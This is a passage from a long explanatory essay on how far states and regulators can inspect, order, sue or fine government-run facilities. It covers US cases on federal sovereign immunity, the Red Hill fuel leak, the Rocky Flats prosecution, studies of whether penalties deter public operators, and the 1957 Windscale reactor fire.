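The order does not cover military personnel or "uniquely military equipment, systems, and operations". OSHA can inspect a civilian mechanic's workshop at a naval shipyard, but it has no authority over the crew of a submarine. British soldiers have more protection in principle, because the 1974 Act covers them, although nobody can prosecute the ministry. American service members also usually cannot sue the government over injuries that arise from their service, because of the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States*.

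Congress could bind federal agencies more tightly. In 1998 it made the Postal Service an ordinary employer under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, so OSHA can now fine it. Private contractors at federal sites are normally ordinary employers too, except those the Department of Energy regulates itself.

### Kentucky asks for permits

Under clean-air law before 1970, federal sites had only to cooperate with regulators "to the extent practicable". A Senate committee found that agencies had been "notoriously laggard", and in 1970 Congress told them to comply with state air pollution requirements to the same extent as anyone else.

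Kentucky's clean air plan forbade anyone to run a source of air pollution without a state permit. In 1972, state officials asked several Army bases, two Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) power plants and a uranium enrichment plant at Paducah to apply. All refused, but they supplied or offered the data the state wanted, and the TVA sent its data on Kentucky's forms. Kentucky sued and lost in the lower courts and then at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hancock v. Train* (1976).

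Justice Byron White, writing for seven of the nine justices, accepted that the sites had to meet Kentucky's emission limits and deadlines. But he found no "clear and unambiguous" sign that Congress had meant to make them get permits. Congress had written "requirements", not "all requirements", and the word could refer to the limits alone. White was also concerned that requiring permits would let Kentucky close a source that had none, even if it met every limit, and so in practice close the base or plant that depended on it.

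Kentucky replied that a duty was meaningless if the state had no administrative means of enforcing it. Justice White answered that states were not the only possible enforcers. This was true but rather optimistic, because the Justice Department objects to one federal agency suing another. Environmental Law Reporter's *Other End-of-Term Supreme Court Decisions* (1976) noted that the Supreme Court reached the same result for water pollution permits on the same day.

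Congress rewrote both the air and water pollution laws in 1977. *Control of pollution from Federal facilities*, the current air provision in the U.S. Code, says that agencies must obey "all" requirements and are subject to "administrative authority, and process and sanctions" in the same way as any nongovernmental body. The water law has nearly the same wording and specifically mentions permits.

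### A weapons plant and its waste

The Department of Energy concluded that its nuclear weapons plants were exempt from the main hazardous-waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA), even for ordinary chemical waste. It relied on a provision that RCRA does not apply to activities covered by the Atomic Energy Act where the two laws conflict.

In May 1983 DOE admitted that its Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had released two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued that September.

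EPA and DOE took their disagreement about the law to the Justice Department rather than to court. The department answered while the groups' case was still pending. In its opinion, *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act*, it advised that a state could not stop a DOE plant from operating by refusing it a permit. It also advised that the waste rules would not apply if they forced DOE to disclose secret nuclear data or kept it from its authorised nuclear work.

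In *LEAF v. Hodel*, which private groups won in 1984, a federal court held that the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act applied to the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant. The ruling opened the weapons plants to outside regulation of their chemical waste, but the Department of Energy remained responsible for their nuclear safety.

### Ohio asks for a fine

By the mid-1980s agencies had to get permits and obey limits, but it was unclear whether a state could punish them for past violations. Ohio sued DOE in 1986 over its uranium plant at Fernald. The government admitted that the plant had contaminated soil, air and surface water with radioactive material and had exceeded some limits in its water permit. The plant had no hazardous-waste permit when Ohio sued. The two sides settled nearly everything except a penalty for past violations. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States Department of Energy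 v. Ohio* (1992) puts that penalty at $250,000.

The case depended on the difference between coercive and punitive fines. Suppose a judge orders a plant to install a filter by June and charges it $10,000 for each day it is late. This is a coercive fine, which the plant can avoid by obeying. A punitive fine is for something the plant has already done. DOE conceded that it could face coercive fines but denied that Congress had agreed to punitive ones.

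The Supreme Court sided with DOE, six to three. Both the water and waste laws let citizens and states sue the United States, but they imposed penalties on a "person". The general definition of that word listed states and cities but not the federal government. Congress had also subjected agencies to "sanctions", but Justice David Souter thought the word could mean only coercive fines. He had the most difficulty with a clause in the water law that made the United States liable for "civil penalties arising under Federal law". He could not say what the clause was for, and suggested as one possible explanation that "someone was careless". Because the clause was unclear, the government kept its immunity from such penalties.

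Justice White, who had written the decision against Kentucky, dissented this time, joined by two other members of the earlier majority. He thought the clause on civil penalties should be read literally. He also pointed out that federal facilities broke the Clean Water Act twice as often as private industry, and that compliance with RCRA was 10 to 15 percent lower at the Departments of Defense and Energy than in private industry.

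Souter had a reasonable answer to the worry that agencies would ignore the law. Coercive fines can grow as large as punitive ones, and officials who defy a judge can go to jail. But an agency incurs no coercive fine until somebody detects the violation, sues and wins an order, so an agency short of money has a reason to put off compliance until someone takes it to court. Souter conceded that some agencies might behave this way.

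### Congress answers again

Within six months, Congress reversed the part of the decision that concerned waste. The *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992*, which became law on 6 October, waives federal agencies' immunity from all civil penalties under hazardous-waste law, "regardless of whether such penalties or fines are punitive or coercive in nature" and whether the violation is isolated or continuing. The drafters evidently chose this wording in response to Souter's opinion. President George H. W. Bush supported the aim of allowing fines when he signed the bill.

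The Act also made it easier for regulators to find and correct violations. States with approved waste programmes can inspect federal sites, and agencies must pay for EPA's inspections. EPA can take administrative action against an agency as it would against a company, but no order becomes final until the agency has had a chance to confer with EPA's administrator.

When EPA fines a federal agency under the Act, the money returns to the federal treasury, but when a state does so, the state keeps the money and the federal government loses it. The Act generally requires states to spend these fines on environmental work, which reduces the temptation to treat a nearby base as a source of revenue.

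Congress kept some protection for federal agencies and their employees. A court cannot convict an agency of a crime under the waste laws, but it can convict the employees responsible, as in Britain. Employees do not pay civil penalties for acts within their official duties.

DOE also won a concession for mixed waste, which is both chemically hazardous and radioactive. The rules limited how long anyone could store such waste untreated, but some of it had no available treatment. Congress exempted DOE from penalties for breaking the storage rule for the first three years, and then for as long as DOE followed a treatment plan approved by the state or EPA. This seems sensible, since fines would not have made treatment available. Where no treatment technology existed, the plan had to include a schedule for developing one, and DOE became liable again if it broke the plan.

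### Who can do what today

The 1992 Act changed only waste law, so a regulator's powers over a federal site still depend on what leaked and where it went. The table leaves out special cases, such as the president's power to exempt some sites.

| Law | Inspect | Order | Sue | Fine the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety (section 19) | OSHA | OSHA, by notice | Nobody | Nobody, except for the Postal Service |
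| Hazardous waste (RCRA) | EPA, states | EPA, states | States, citizens | EPA, states |
| Clean Air Act | EPA, states | EPA, states | States, citizens | EPA; states in some regions |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | EPA, states | EPA, states | States, citizens | EPA, states |
| Clean Water Act | EPA, states | States | States, citizens | Nobody for past violations |
| Superfund | EPA, states | EPA, if the Justice Department agrees | States, citizens, within limits | EPA, for breaking a clean-up agreement |

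The system is weakest on water pollution. Because of the Ohio case, EPA still does not fine federal agencies for past violations, according to its page *Clean Water Act (CWA) and Federal Facilities*, updated in September 2025. Instead, it sends the polluting agency a notice and negotiates a compliance agreement that both must sign. The same limits apply to the laws on toxic substances, pesticides and emergency planning, according to EPA's *Overview of the Enforcement Process for Federal Facilities*.

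Contractors do not have the protection that federal agencies have. EPA can use its full powers, including fines, against a private company working at a federal site, so an agency and its contractor may face very different consequences for the same leak. The difference is even greater in criminal law. At DOE's Rocky Flats plant, for example, prosecutors charged the contractor but not the department.

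The Justice Department advised in July 1997 that EPA could fine other federal agencies under the Clean Air Act. *Guidance on Implementation of EPA's Penalty/Compliance Order Authority Against Federal Agencies* (Herman, 1998) sets out how EPA's regional offices should do this. The fines can reach $37,500 a day for each violation and are normally capped at $295,000, though EPA and the Justice Department can agree to exceed the cap. A fine of that size may matter to a base commander even if it is too small to matter to the Department of Defense.

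Whether a state can impose a punitive fine on a federal agency for breaking air pollution law depends on where the site is. In 1977 Congress tried to make agencies subject to the same air law as everyone else, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether the wording waives the government's immunity from punitive fines. The court whose region includes Tennessee ruled in 1999 that it does, and the court whose region includes Florida ruled in 2003 that it does not.

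Superfund, the law on cleaning up contaminated sites, relies more on agreements. A federal agency responsible for one of the worst sites must sign a clean-up agreement with EPA, which can charge it penalties for missed deadlines. The agency pays from its own budget, not from the Superfund trust fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2012).

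An agency can also argue that it lacks the money to comply. Officials may not commit money that Congress has not approved, and most environmental laws excuse an agency if the president asked for the money and Congress refused. EPA calls such refusals extremely rare. A long-standing executive order requires agency heads to request enough money to comply, so an agency that never asked for it has a weak defense.

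### Why EPA cannot sue

Under the Justice Department's "unitary executive" theory, EPA cannot take another executive agency to court, and none of these waivers changes that. The department reasons that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so a judge who settled a dispute between two agencies would be taking over the president's job.

The theory allows EPA's own orders and fines because these stay inside the executive branch. EPA files a complaint, and the other agency has 30 days to answer it. One of EPA's administrative law judges hears the evidence and decides the case, and the head of the other agency can then ask to meet EPA's administrator. If they still disagree, the president can settle the matter. EPA issued eight drinking-water orders to federal sites in the 2019 fiscal year.

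The theory has some merit. Voters can blame a president for a polluting base, and a quick settlement between two agencies may clean up a site sooner than years of litigation. But the people who drink the water have no part in a settlement within the executive branch. EPA (2025), a briefing from October 2024, lists the theory among the limits on the agency's enforcement tools. It also notes that Superfund orders against federal agencies need the agreement of the Justice Department, which defends those agencies in court.

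Congress can waive sovereign immunity by statute, but if the Justice Department is right about the Constitution, no statute could let the EPA sue the Navy. In February 2025 President Trump further tightened presidential control with Executive Order 14215, which made the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general binding on executive branch employees, including those at independent regulatory agencies such as the NRC.

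States, tribes and citizens do not work for the president, so the theory does not stop them from suing. They are the only enforcers who can take an unwilling agency to court. Citizens must give notice before suing, and they usually cannot sue while EPA or the state is already diligently pursuing the same violation. They also need money, lawyers and a way to find out what happened. A state has its own inspectors and can issue an order within days.

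### Red Hill

Hawaii used that power against the Navy in 2021. The Navy's Red Hill fuel depot, built into a ridge near Pearl Harbor during the Second World War, had 20 enormous tanks about 100 feet above an aquifer that supplies much of Honolulu's water. A tank leaked about 27,000 gallons in 2014. In 2015, EPA and the state negotiated an agreement that gave the Navy roughly two decades to improve the tanks, and the depot stayed open.

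In May 2021 an operating error sent fuel into a drain pipe in the fire-suppression system, where it sat unnoticed for six months. On 20 November a vehicle struck the pipe and the fuel escaped. Some of it reached a Navy well that was part of a water system serving about 93,000 people. Within days families in military housing reported that their tap water smelled of fuel, and many had to move into hotels.

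On 6 December the state health department ordered the Navy to stop operating the tanks, treat the contaminated water and prepare to empty the depot. The Navy contested the order at a state hearing and lost, and the department made the order final on 3 January 2022. A month later the Justice Department challenged it in state and federal court. On 7 March, before any judge had ruled, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin announced that he would close the depot permanently. The government dropped its lawsuits in April.

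The state's order probably mattered a good deal, since it turned a request into a legal duty that the Navy had to obey or contest publicly. But Hawaii's members of Congress and thousands of military families were also demanding closure, and Austin argued that such a large central depot no longer suited the way the forces would fight in the Pacific. The courts never decided whether the state could have forced the Navy to empty the tanks. The state had known about the danger since at least 2014, but it used its emergency power only after people had drunk the water.

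The depot took a long time to close after the order because the military had to repair the pipes before it could move the fuel safely. It began draining the tanks in October 2023 and removed most of the roughly 100 million gallons by the end of that year. EPA had by then signed its own consent order with the Navy, covering the closure and the safety of the drinking water. Residents sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, in which Congress waived the federal government's immunity for many kinds of negligence. The government admitted liability but disputed how badly the fuel had harmed them, and in May 2025 a federal judge awarded damages to the 17 people whose claims had served as test cases.

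## Whether punishment changes a government operator

A power to fine a military base or prosecute a ministry is useful only if punishment changes what the operator does. Supporters argue that a state operator will put off expensive repairs until a court makes delay cost more. Opponents reply that taxpayers or contractors end up paying, and that frightened officials learn to hide problems instead of fixing them. Both sides can cite Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant in Colorado that federal agents searched in 1989.

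### The search

Rocky Flats, eight miles south of Boulder, made plutonium triggers for nuclear bombs. About 40,000 people worked there between 1952 and 1989, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Then* (2014). The Department of Energy owned the plant, and Rockwell International ran it under contract in the 1980s. Contractors earned a profit based on "subjective performance ratings" and were protected from most financial risks, according to a history on the department's website, *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (Buffer, 2003).

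According to Hassler's *Congressional Oversight of Federal Environmental Prosecutions* (1994), neither the state nor the federal government had taken significant civil action against the Rocky Flats plant. His figures imply that the largest previous fine at any DOE site was about $100,000. Yet *Showdown at Rocky Flats* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reports that in December 1988 DOE itself had called the plant's groundwater the greatest environmental hazard at its nuclear facilities.

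By June 1989, the FBI and EPA had been investigating the plant for two years, an FBI official told the Los Angeles Times (1989). The allegations included contaminated groundwater and secret burning of radioactive and hazardous waste in an incinerator that DOE had ordered shut. *Fifty for 150* (Young, 2026) recounts that FBI agent Jon Lipsky arrived on 6 June for what the staff thought was a briefing on ecoterrorism. About 70 FBI agents and EPA staff then searched the plant. They took 135 boxes of records, and investigators collected another 49 from DOE's offices in Albuquerque, according to Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*.

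The Justice Department held that EPA could not sue DOE, but this did not rule out a criminal search. The search needed a judge's warrant, and Hassler reports that every level of the Justice Department approved the search.

### What the grand jury heard

Two months later the government convened a special grand jury, a panel of 23 citizens who would hear the prosecutors' evidence in private and decide whether to bring charges. They met for a week each month for two years and heard 110 witnesses.

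Much of the testimony concerned "pondcrete", hazardous waste that the plant stored in concrete-like blocks. A worker testified that he had warned his foreman about leaking blocks, and that the foreman told him to cap the soft ones with concrete to fool inspectors. A DOE inspector said that after he reported leaks, the plant's manager built a fence to keep him away from the blocks. Another worker said managers threatened her after she talked to the FBI. The jurors also heard that chromic acid spilled in February 1989 and reached nearby creeks after sprinklers sprayed it over frozen fields.

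This testimony bears on the claim that punishment leads people to hide problems. If the witnesses were right, people at Rocky Flats hid problems when regulators had hardly punished anyone there, so fear of heavy fines was probably not the main reason. Several jurors blamed the managers' fear of bad publicity, and a contractor whose profit depends on its ratings has another reason to keep quiet. Heavier penalties could still have led people to hide more.

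### Why prosecutors charged only the company

By August 1991 the jurors wanted to indict Rockwell, five of its managers, three DOE managers and EG&G, the company that had taken over the plant. They did not know that the prosecutors had been negotiating a plea bargain with Rockwell for nine months. In November Mike Norton, the chief federal prosecutor in Colorado, told them that the settlement charged no individuals. When they objected, he said he would not sign any indictments. A judge later confirmed that the jurors could not force him to sign.

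Prosecutors cited a lack of evidence, according to High Country News. They also told the sentencing judge, in a 128-page memorandum quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that hazardous waste had gone through the incinerator but that they would not bring charges over it because DOE had "endorsed and directed" the practice "at a broad institutional level".

This reason is understandable, since a jury might well hesitate to convict a manager for doing what the government had asked. But it also means that the more firmly a department supports an illegal practice, the harder it is to punish anyone for it. The department has immunity, and its employees and contractors can say they did what it asked. The British authorities reached a similar result after the Castlemartin explosion, when they charged the contractor and censured the ministry.

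The prosecutors also rejected the most alarming allegation, that workers secretly kept burning waste after the shutdown order of December 1988. Hassler says the lead FBI agent still believed it, but the other principal members of the team did not. According to High Country News, the jurors concluded that Rockwell had illegally burned hazardous waste over nine years. The two findings are mostly compatible, since the prosecutors rejected only the claim of burning after the order.

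On 26 March 1992 Rockwell agreed to plead guilty to ten environmental crimes and pay $18.5 million. In return, according to Calhoun's *Wake-up Call*, the government promised not to bring further environmental charges. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant* reports that the fine was the second largest ever for illegal pollution.

The jurors had also wanted to publish a report. The prosecutors in Colorado supported this, but officials in Washington decided that the law allowed such reports only about organised crime. The jurors wrote one anyway, and 19 of them signed it. In it, Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) accused DOE and its contractors of a "criminal enterprise" that would continue until they "are made subject to the law". Norton and his lead prosecutor, Ken Fimberg, told the jurors that some of their statements lacked evidence. This criticism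 was probably fair, though the Justice Department had refused to let Fimberg help them write the report.

Fimberg included some of the same criticism in the sentencing memorandum, blaming a DOE "culture" of hostility to outside regulation and writing that DOE's office at the plant "identified with rather than regulated Rockwell." The court record therefore contained harsh criticism of the department, but Rockwell was the only defendant.

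### The congressional inquiry

A House subcommittee under Howard Wolpe reviewed the case and published its findings in January 1993. According to *Report charges feds pulled punches on criminal probe*, the subcommittee argued that the settlement had protected Rockwell and its workers from other federal and state prosecutions and saved the company millions of dollars in further fines. It also blamed DOE for failing to control its contractors and wrote that Justice Department officials in Washington "appeared to place little value on environmental crimes".

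Hassler, who had worked on the case for the Justice Department in 1990 and 1991, replied that the subcommittee had mistaken one of the Colorado prosecutors for a Washington one. With that corrected, the two Washington lawyers had wanted fines of $4 million to $6 million, while one Colorado lawyer wanted $20 million and the other $1 million. Hassler was defending his former office, but the error he describes is specific and damages the subcommittee's claim that Washington had undercut Colorado over the fine. Calhoun reports that the Justice Department later published its own rebuttal. Hassler's correction does not affect the dispute over the grand jury's report, where Washington clearly overruled the Colorado prosecutors.

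The range of figures also matters for deterrence. Four lawyers who knew the evidence at Rocky Flats disagreed by a factor of 20 about the right fine, so a plant manager in 1985 could hardly have estimated it. The chance of any penalty must also have looked close to zero.

### Who bears the penalty

When a government indemnifies a contractor, it promises to cover some of the contractor's losses. This is reasonable at a weapons plant, where an accident could cost more than the company is worth. But if the indemnity covers fines, taxpayers pay them and the company has little financial reason to change. If the contractor has to pay the fines itself, it does lose money, but bidders for the next contract may ask for a higher fee to cover the risk.

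Rockwell's settlement put the fine on the company. DOE had chosen the contractor, set its incentives and approved the use of the incinerator, but the conviction itself took nothing from the department's budget. This is a strong argument against relying on contractor fines alone, but a weaker one against penalties in general, because Congress could make the department pay as well. It did so for hazardous waste in the 1992 Act, six months after Rockwell's plea.

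Managers could also face prison, which no indemnity can cover, and the jurors wanted to charge three DOE managers personally. Barry Hartman, who ran the Justice Department's environment division, objected that these were decent people with families who could lose everything. The risk of losing everything would also have made other managers pay attention, but it could make them less willing to put a problem in writing. The case offers no evidence about which effect would have been larger, because nobody indicted the three managers.

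### The search and the end of the Cold War

After the search, DOE suspended nuclear operations at the plant to deal with environmental and safety concerns, and replaced Rockwell with EG&G in January 1990. The Cold War was ending, but Buffer attributes the suspension to the search, and the timing is consistent with that.

The search probably stopped production at the plant, but the end of the Cold War is probably why the plant never made weapons parts again. A suspension normally ends once the operator has fixed the problems, and during an arms race the government would have had a powerful reason to restart production. But the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and demand for new warheads fell.

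The sudden halt also created a hazard by leaving large quantities of plutonium and other dangerous substances at the site, which then needed a sizeable workforce and budget just to keep it safe and secure. An orderly shutdown might have avoided some of this, but nobody had been planning one.

It is much less clear that the search changed DOE as a whole. Congress had already created the DNFSB in 1988, and DOE had ordered the incinerator shut that December. Hartman wanted the prosecutors to attribute DOE's failures to attitudes that predated Admiral James Watkins, who became energy secretary three months before the search. If Hartman was right, the department had already begun to change, but he was also protecting the administration he worked for. In early 1992, the jurors thought the crimes were still going on. When Hazel O'Leary offered in 1993 to accept outside regulation, DOE gave the end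 of the Cold War as its reason.

A single dramatic case can frighten people for a while, but deterrence depends on whether they expect another. Managers at other sites had little reason to expect a search of their own. One prosecutor told the Wolpe subcommittee that at least two of DOE's 16 other facilities were worse than Rocky Flats. Hassler knew of no other federal prosecutor who had taken comparable action against a DOE facility.

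### Comparing public and private operators

Konisky and Teodoro found more violations at public facilities than at private ones, but public power plants and hospitals were less likely to be fined. They explain this leniency by arguing that a regulator punishes a violation when tolerating it would be worse for the regulator than punishing it. Punishing a public agency is harder for the regulator, they argue, because the agency is more likely to persuade a court or legislature to overturn the penalty, and because the regulator may depend on the agency's services or sympathise with its managers.

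The estimates also allowed for differences between states and years. The data covered nearly every regulated facility of the types studied, rather than a small sample.

Most public and private facilities complied most of the time, and ownership changed the odds of a violation only modestly. In a typical year, about 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking some air pollution rule, and just over 5% were "high-priority violators". Water utilities averaged 0.15 health violations and 0.69 testing or reporting violations a year.

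Undetected violations are a more serious limitation. Federal auditors found in 2011 that states did not report all drinking-water violations to EPA. Konisky and Teodoro argue that if underreporting differed by ownership, officials would probably have shielded public utilities, so the true gap would be larger. That is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it.

A bigger problem is that the study measures who breaks the rules and who gets punished, not whether punishment works. In three of its four models of compliance, facilities that regulators had acted against one year had more violations the next. Regulators go after the worst offenders, who tend to keep offending, so this does not mean that enforcement backfired. The study included past enforcement only to make the comparison of owners fairer.

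### Does enforcement reduce later violations?

The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson tested this more directly under the Clean Water Act. The University of Kansas's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises their study. They followed large facilities in six states month by month from September 1997 to January 2016. The sample contained 728 private facilities, 1,346 municipal sewage works and 441 other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants.

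Earnhart and Jacobson found that government facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action against them, but found no significant effect at private facilities. This is nearly the opposite of what Wilson and Rachal would have predicted. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that non-financial and institutional forces may motivate public managers. A town official who has to explain a violation to voters or the local newspaper may care about it more than the size of the fine would suggest.

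The result is encouraging for people who favour penalties, but regulators often act after an unusually bad spell, when some improvement would follow anyway. That should have made enforcement look effective at private facilities too, so it does not easily explain the difference. Because the enforcement actions included many kinds of legal and administrative measures, the study supports enforcement in general better than it supports fines in particular.

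Evidence from government facilities also conflicts with parts of Konisky and Teodoro's account. Municipal sewage works committed more pollution violations than private facilities, as their theory predicts, but regulators acted against them more often, contrary to the theory. Other government facilities committed fewer pollution violations than private ones and faced less enforcement. Sewage works may have a harder job, because they cannot refuse what a town sends down its drains.

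### The dispute over drinking water

In *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, a later study of drinking water, Fu, Liu and Swallow linked more than two million violation records to the owners of water systems. Like Konisky and Teodoro, they found that public systems had significantly more health-related violations than private ones. But they also found that public systems had fewer failures to test and report, whereas Konisky and Teodoro found more.

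The samples may explain the difference. Konisky and Teodoro studied only utilities serving at least 10,000 people, while federal rules cover systems with as few as 15 connections. Small systems break the rules more often. Fu and colleagues also compared systems within the same municipality and found that local conditions explained much of the variation. They criticised an earlier study by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, which had concluded that ownership made little difference, for not fully controlling for such conditions. Konisky and Teodoro, however, interpreted that study's results as showing several differences.

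FMLink's *Is your facility’s drinking water safe?* (2018) also cites a report by an industry group for private water companies that its members' systems were less likely to break the rules than municipal ones. The group has an interest in that result, and a count of recorded violations may make systems that skip tests look better than they are.

Fu and colleagues suspect that some private systems skip required samples deliberately. A missed sample costs a utility little, while one that reveals contamination can force it to buy new treatment equipment. In the official comments on violations, they found many private systems that had missed a required sample and never submitted it. This is some of the better evidence that the cost of being caught can lead an operator to stop looking for problems. However, it concerns private companies, which may fear the cost of the equipment more than the fine.

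### Punishing executives in China

China has tried holding the managers of state-owned companies personally responsible. From 2016 the central government told every level of government to adopt rules that hold executives liable for life for major decisions that break regulations or lose state assets. Executives can face public criticism, pay cuts, dismissal or a ban from the industry. All 31 provinces had adopted such rules by 2021.

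Liu, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Executive Accountability Systems and the Environmental Violations of State-Owned Enterprises in China*, used the staggered adoption of the accountability rules to estimate their effect on pollution. They studied 6,718 yearly observations of listed companies in heavily polluting industries from 2013 to 2021. The rules reduced a company's chance of an environmental violation in a given year by 2.8 percentage points, a large effect given that the average across the whole sample was only 4.8%. The effect was not significant in the year of adoption but appeared in the years after, and it was stronger in companies with weaker oversight.

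The study also found more spending on green investment, more green patents and somewhat better internal controls, which suggests that companies did more than hide their violations. But the data include only violations that local environmental bureaus disclosed, so a company that hid its violations successfully would appear compliant. The rules also mainly concerned bad investments and irregular business decisions, not pollution. The companies have shares and profits, and their executives depend on the state for their careers. A DOE site manager or a naval officer also depends on the state, but may earn promotion by meeting a production target set by the state itself.

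### From waterworks to weapons plants

A penalty could affect a weapons plant differently from the facilities in these studies. Towns lack the allies that DOE and the armed forces have in the cabinet and Congress, and even a small fine can upset a town's budget. At a weapons plant, the penalty often falls on a contractor rather than directly on the department.

Violations were also harder to detect at Rocky Flats than they are at a water utility. A utility regularly samples for well-known contaminants, and customers may notice a problem. Much of the work at Rocky Flats was secret, and investigators needed insiders and a search warrant to find out what had happened. Konisky and Teodoro's sample included no weapons plants, and only 64 of its 532 public power plants and hospitals were federal.

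Operators violate pollution limits often enough for the violations to be counted, but serious nuclear accidents are so rare that no study could directly measure how fines affect them. An operator might respond to penalties by improving its sampling and paperwork without addressing an unlikely but catastrophic hazard.

### What would settle it

American law happens to allow a fair test of whether fines change how a government operator behaves. Since 1992, states have been able to fine federal sites for past hazardous-waste violations but not for past water pollution. Researchers could compare how both kinds of violation changed at the same federal sites before and after 1992, using private sites to account for general trends. If fines work, waste violations should have fallen more than water violations at federal sites, and the difference should be larger there than at private sites.

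The end of the Cold War would complicate this comparison, because many weapons plants stopped production at about the same time. Researchers could reduce the problem by including military bases and federal hospitals whose work changed less. They could also make a later comparison between regions, because appeals courts disagree on whether states can fine federal sites for air pollution, though EPA can fine those sites under the air law in every region.

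To test whether punishment changes a government operator's behaviour, researchers would need both records of violations and measurements that the operator does not control, such as groundwater samples taken by outsiders. The records alone could mislead, because states that can keep the fines have a reason to inspect more, and operators that fear fines have a reason to report less. Reported violations and new contamination should both fall if punishment improves behaviour, but only the reports would fall if it mainly leads operators to hide violations.

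## Whether the lack of an outside regulator causes accidents

Reactor accidents are too rare for the statistical methods that researchers have used on waterworks, so people who think the lack of an outside regulator causes disasters have to argue from single cases. Britain and the Soviet Union designed, built and ran the reactors that had accidents at Windscale, England, in 1957 and Chernobyl, Soviet Ukraine, in 1986, and no outside body in either country was strong enough to stop them. These accidents support the argument only if somebody knew of the danger in time, those who knew failed to act, and an independent regulator would have done better. The US Navy's reactors have no outside regulator and no reported accident, so the arrangement does not always lead to one.

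### Pressure on the Windscale piles

The two Windscale reactors, then called "piles", stood on the coast of Cumberland and made plutonium for Britain's first atomic bombs. Pile No. 1 started up in October 1950 and Pile No. 2 in June 1951. Each was a huge stack of graphite blocks with horizontal channels for cans of uranium metal. Fans blew air through the channels to cool the fuel, and the air left through a tall chimney. Late in construction, the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on adding filters at the top of the chimneys, which some of his colleagues thought was a waste of money.

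By 1957 the piles belonged to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a state body. The government was in a hurry to develop a hydrogen bomb, partly because an international ban on testing seemed possible and partly because it hoped to win back nuclear cooperation with the United States. The Authority therefore began to make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in such bombs, by irradiating cartridges of a lithium-magnesium alloy that burns easily. Engineers also trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans, because the metal absorbed neutrons that could have made bomb material. Both changes increased output but left less margin if a pile overheated.

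### The heating procedure and the fire

Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy. If they all fall back at once, the graphite heats up suddenly. Windscale's staff learned this in 1952, when the temperature in a reactor rose for no obvious reason. From then on they periodically released the energy on purpose, a procedure called annealing. They cut the airflow, ran the reactor at low power until the graphite began to release its energy, then shut the reactor down and let the release spread through the core by itself, though it did not always reach every part.

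Operators began to anneal Pile No. 1 on 7 October 1957. By the next morning most of the thermometers showed falling temperatures, so the operators thought the release of stored energy was dying out and heated the pile a second time. But the thermometers had been placed for normal operation, not annealing, and they missed the hottest parts of the core. The official inquiry concluded that the second heating came too soon and raised the temperature too fast. It probably burst a fuel can, and the exposed uranium oxidised and eventually ignited the fuel around it. Some later writers suspect that the lithium cartridges started the fire instead.

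On 10 October instruments detected radioactivity in the chimney. The operators increased the airflow to cool the core, which fed the fire. That afternoon workers opened a channel and saw fuel glowing red. They pushed fuel out of the surrounding channels to make a firebreak, and early the next morning they tried carbon dioxide, which had no effect. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, then had hoses connected to the channels, although water on burning metal could have produced hydrogen and caused an explosion. The water had little effect until he also shut off the air, and then the fire died down.

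The smoke carried radioactive iodine, caesium and strontium. Iodine falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, particularly in children. The authorities confiscated and disposed of milk from 200 square miles of countryside (Flynn 2023, *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*). A common estimate is that the release will have caused about 100 fatal cancers and 90 non-fatal ones. The estimate comes from models that apply a very small risk to a very large population, and epidemiological studies suggest that the true number is lower.

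### An inquiry by the operator

On 15 October the Authority appointed a committee of inquiry with the approval of the prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Its chairman, Sir William Penney, directed the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment, which designed the bombs for which the pile supplied material. One member was deputy director of the Authority's laboratory at Harwell, and the other two were professors on its panel of engineering consultants. When an MP asked for an independent committee, Macmillan responded by describing this committee, according to Hansard (1957).

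Penney's committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits in nine days. Despite its membership, the committee was frank, as Haddon-Cave's Nimrod review later was. It found that the operators had no proper manual for annealing, that the instruments were inadequate, and that responsibility within the Authority was unclear.

The public did not see that frankness. On 8 November Macmillan told MPs that he was anxious to give them "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957). He published a White Paper with a "less technical version" of the committee's findings but withheld the report itself. His reasons, as quoted by a speaker in the House of Lords on 21 November, were that it was a technical document about "a defence installation", that readers would need to know a good deal about the pile, and that publishing it would not be in the national interest (Hansard, 1957, separate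 volume). Macmillan was also negotiating for access to American nuclear secrets, and historians generally think he feared that the report would make Congress doubt British competence. The full text became public only in January 1988.

### What a regulator could have done at Windscale

The Authority's staff knew about the stored energy and knew that annealing could be unpredictable. An inspector who had to approve each anneal would not have needed rare expertise to ask for written instructions, or to ask whether the thermometers were in the hottest places and how the new cartridges would behave if the core overheated. A regulator with the power to withhold permission would have had a fair chance of getting answers before October 1957.

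An outside regulator would probably have improved the procedure, but it would have had much less chance of relieving the pressure to hurry production at the piles. That pressure came from the hydrogen bomb, which was among the government's highest military priorities, and a minister could have overruled any inspector who delayed it for long. In addition, no one fully understood how irradiated graphite behaved, and most of the people who understood it best worked for the Authority.

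Cockcroft's filters complicate the argument. They caught part of the radioactive dust, and they were there because Cockcroft, a senior insider, had insisted on this unpopular precaution without a regulator to back him. Rickover thought safety should work in roughly this way, but it made the public's protection depend on who happened to be involved in the decision.

### A licensing law with an exemption

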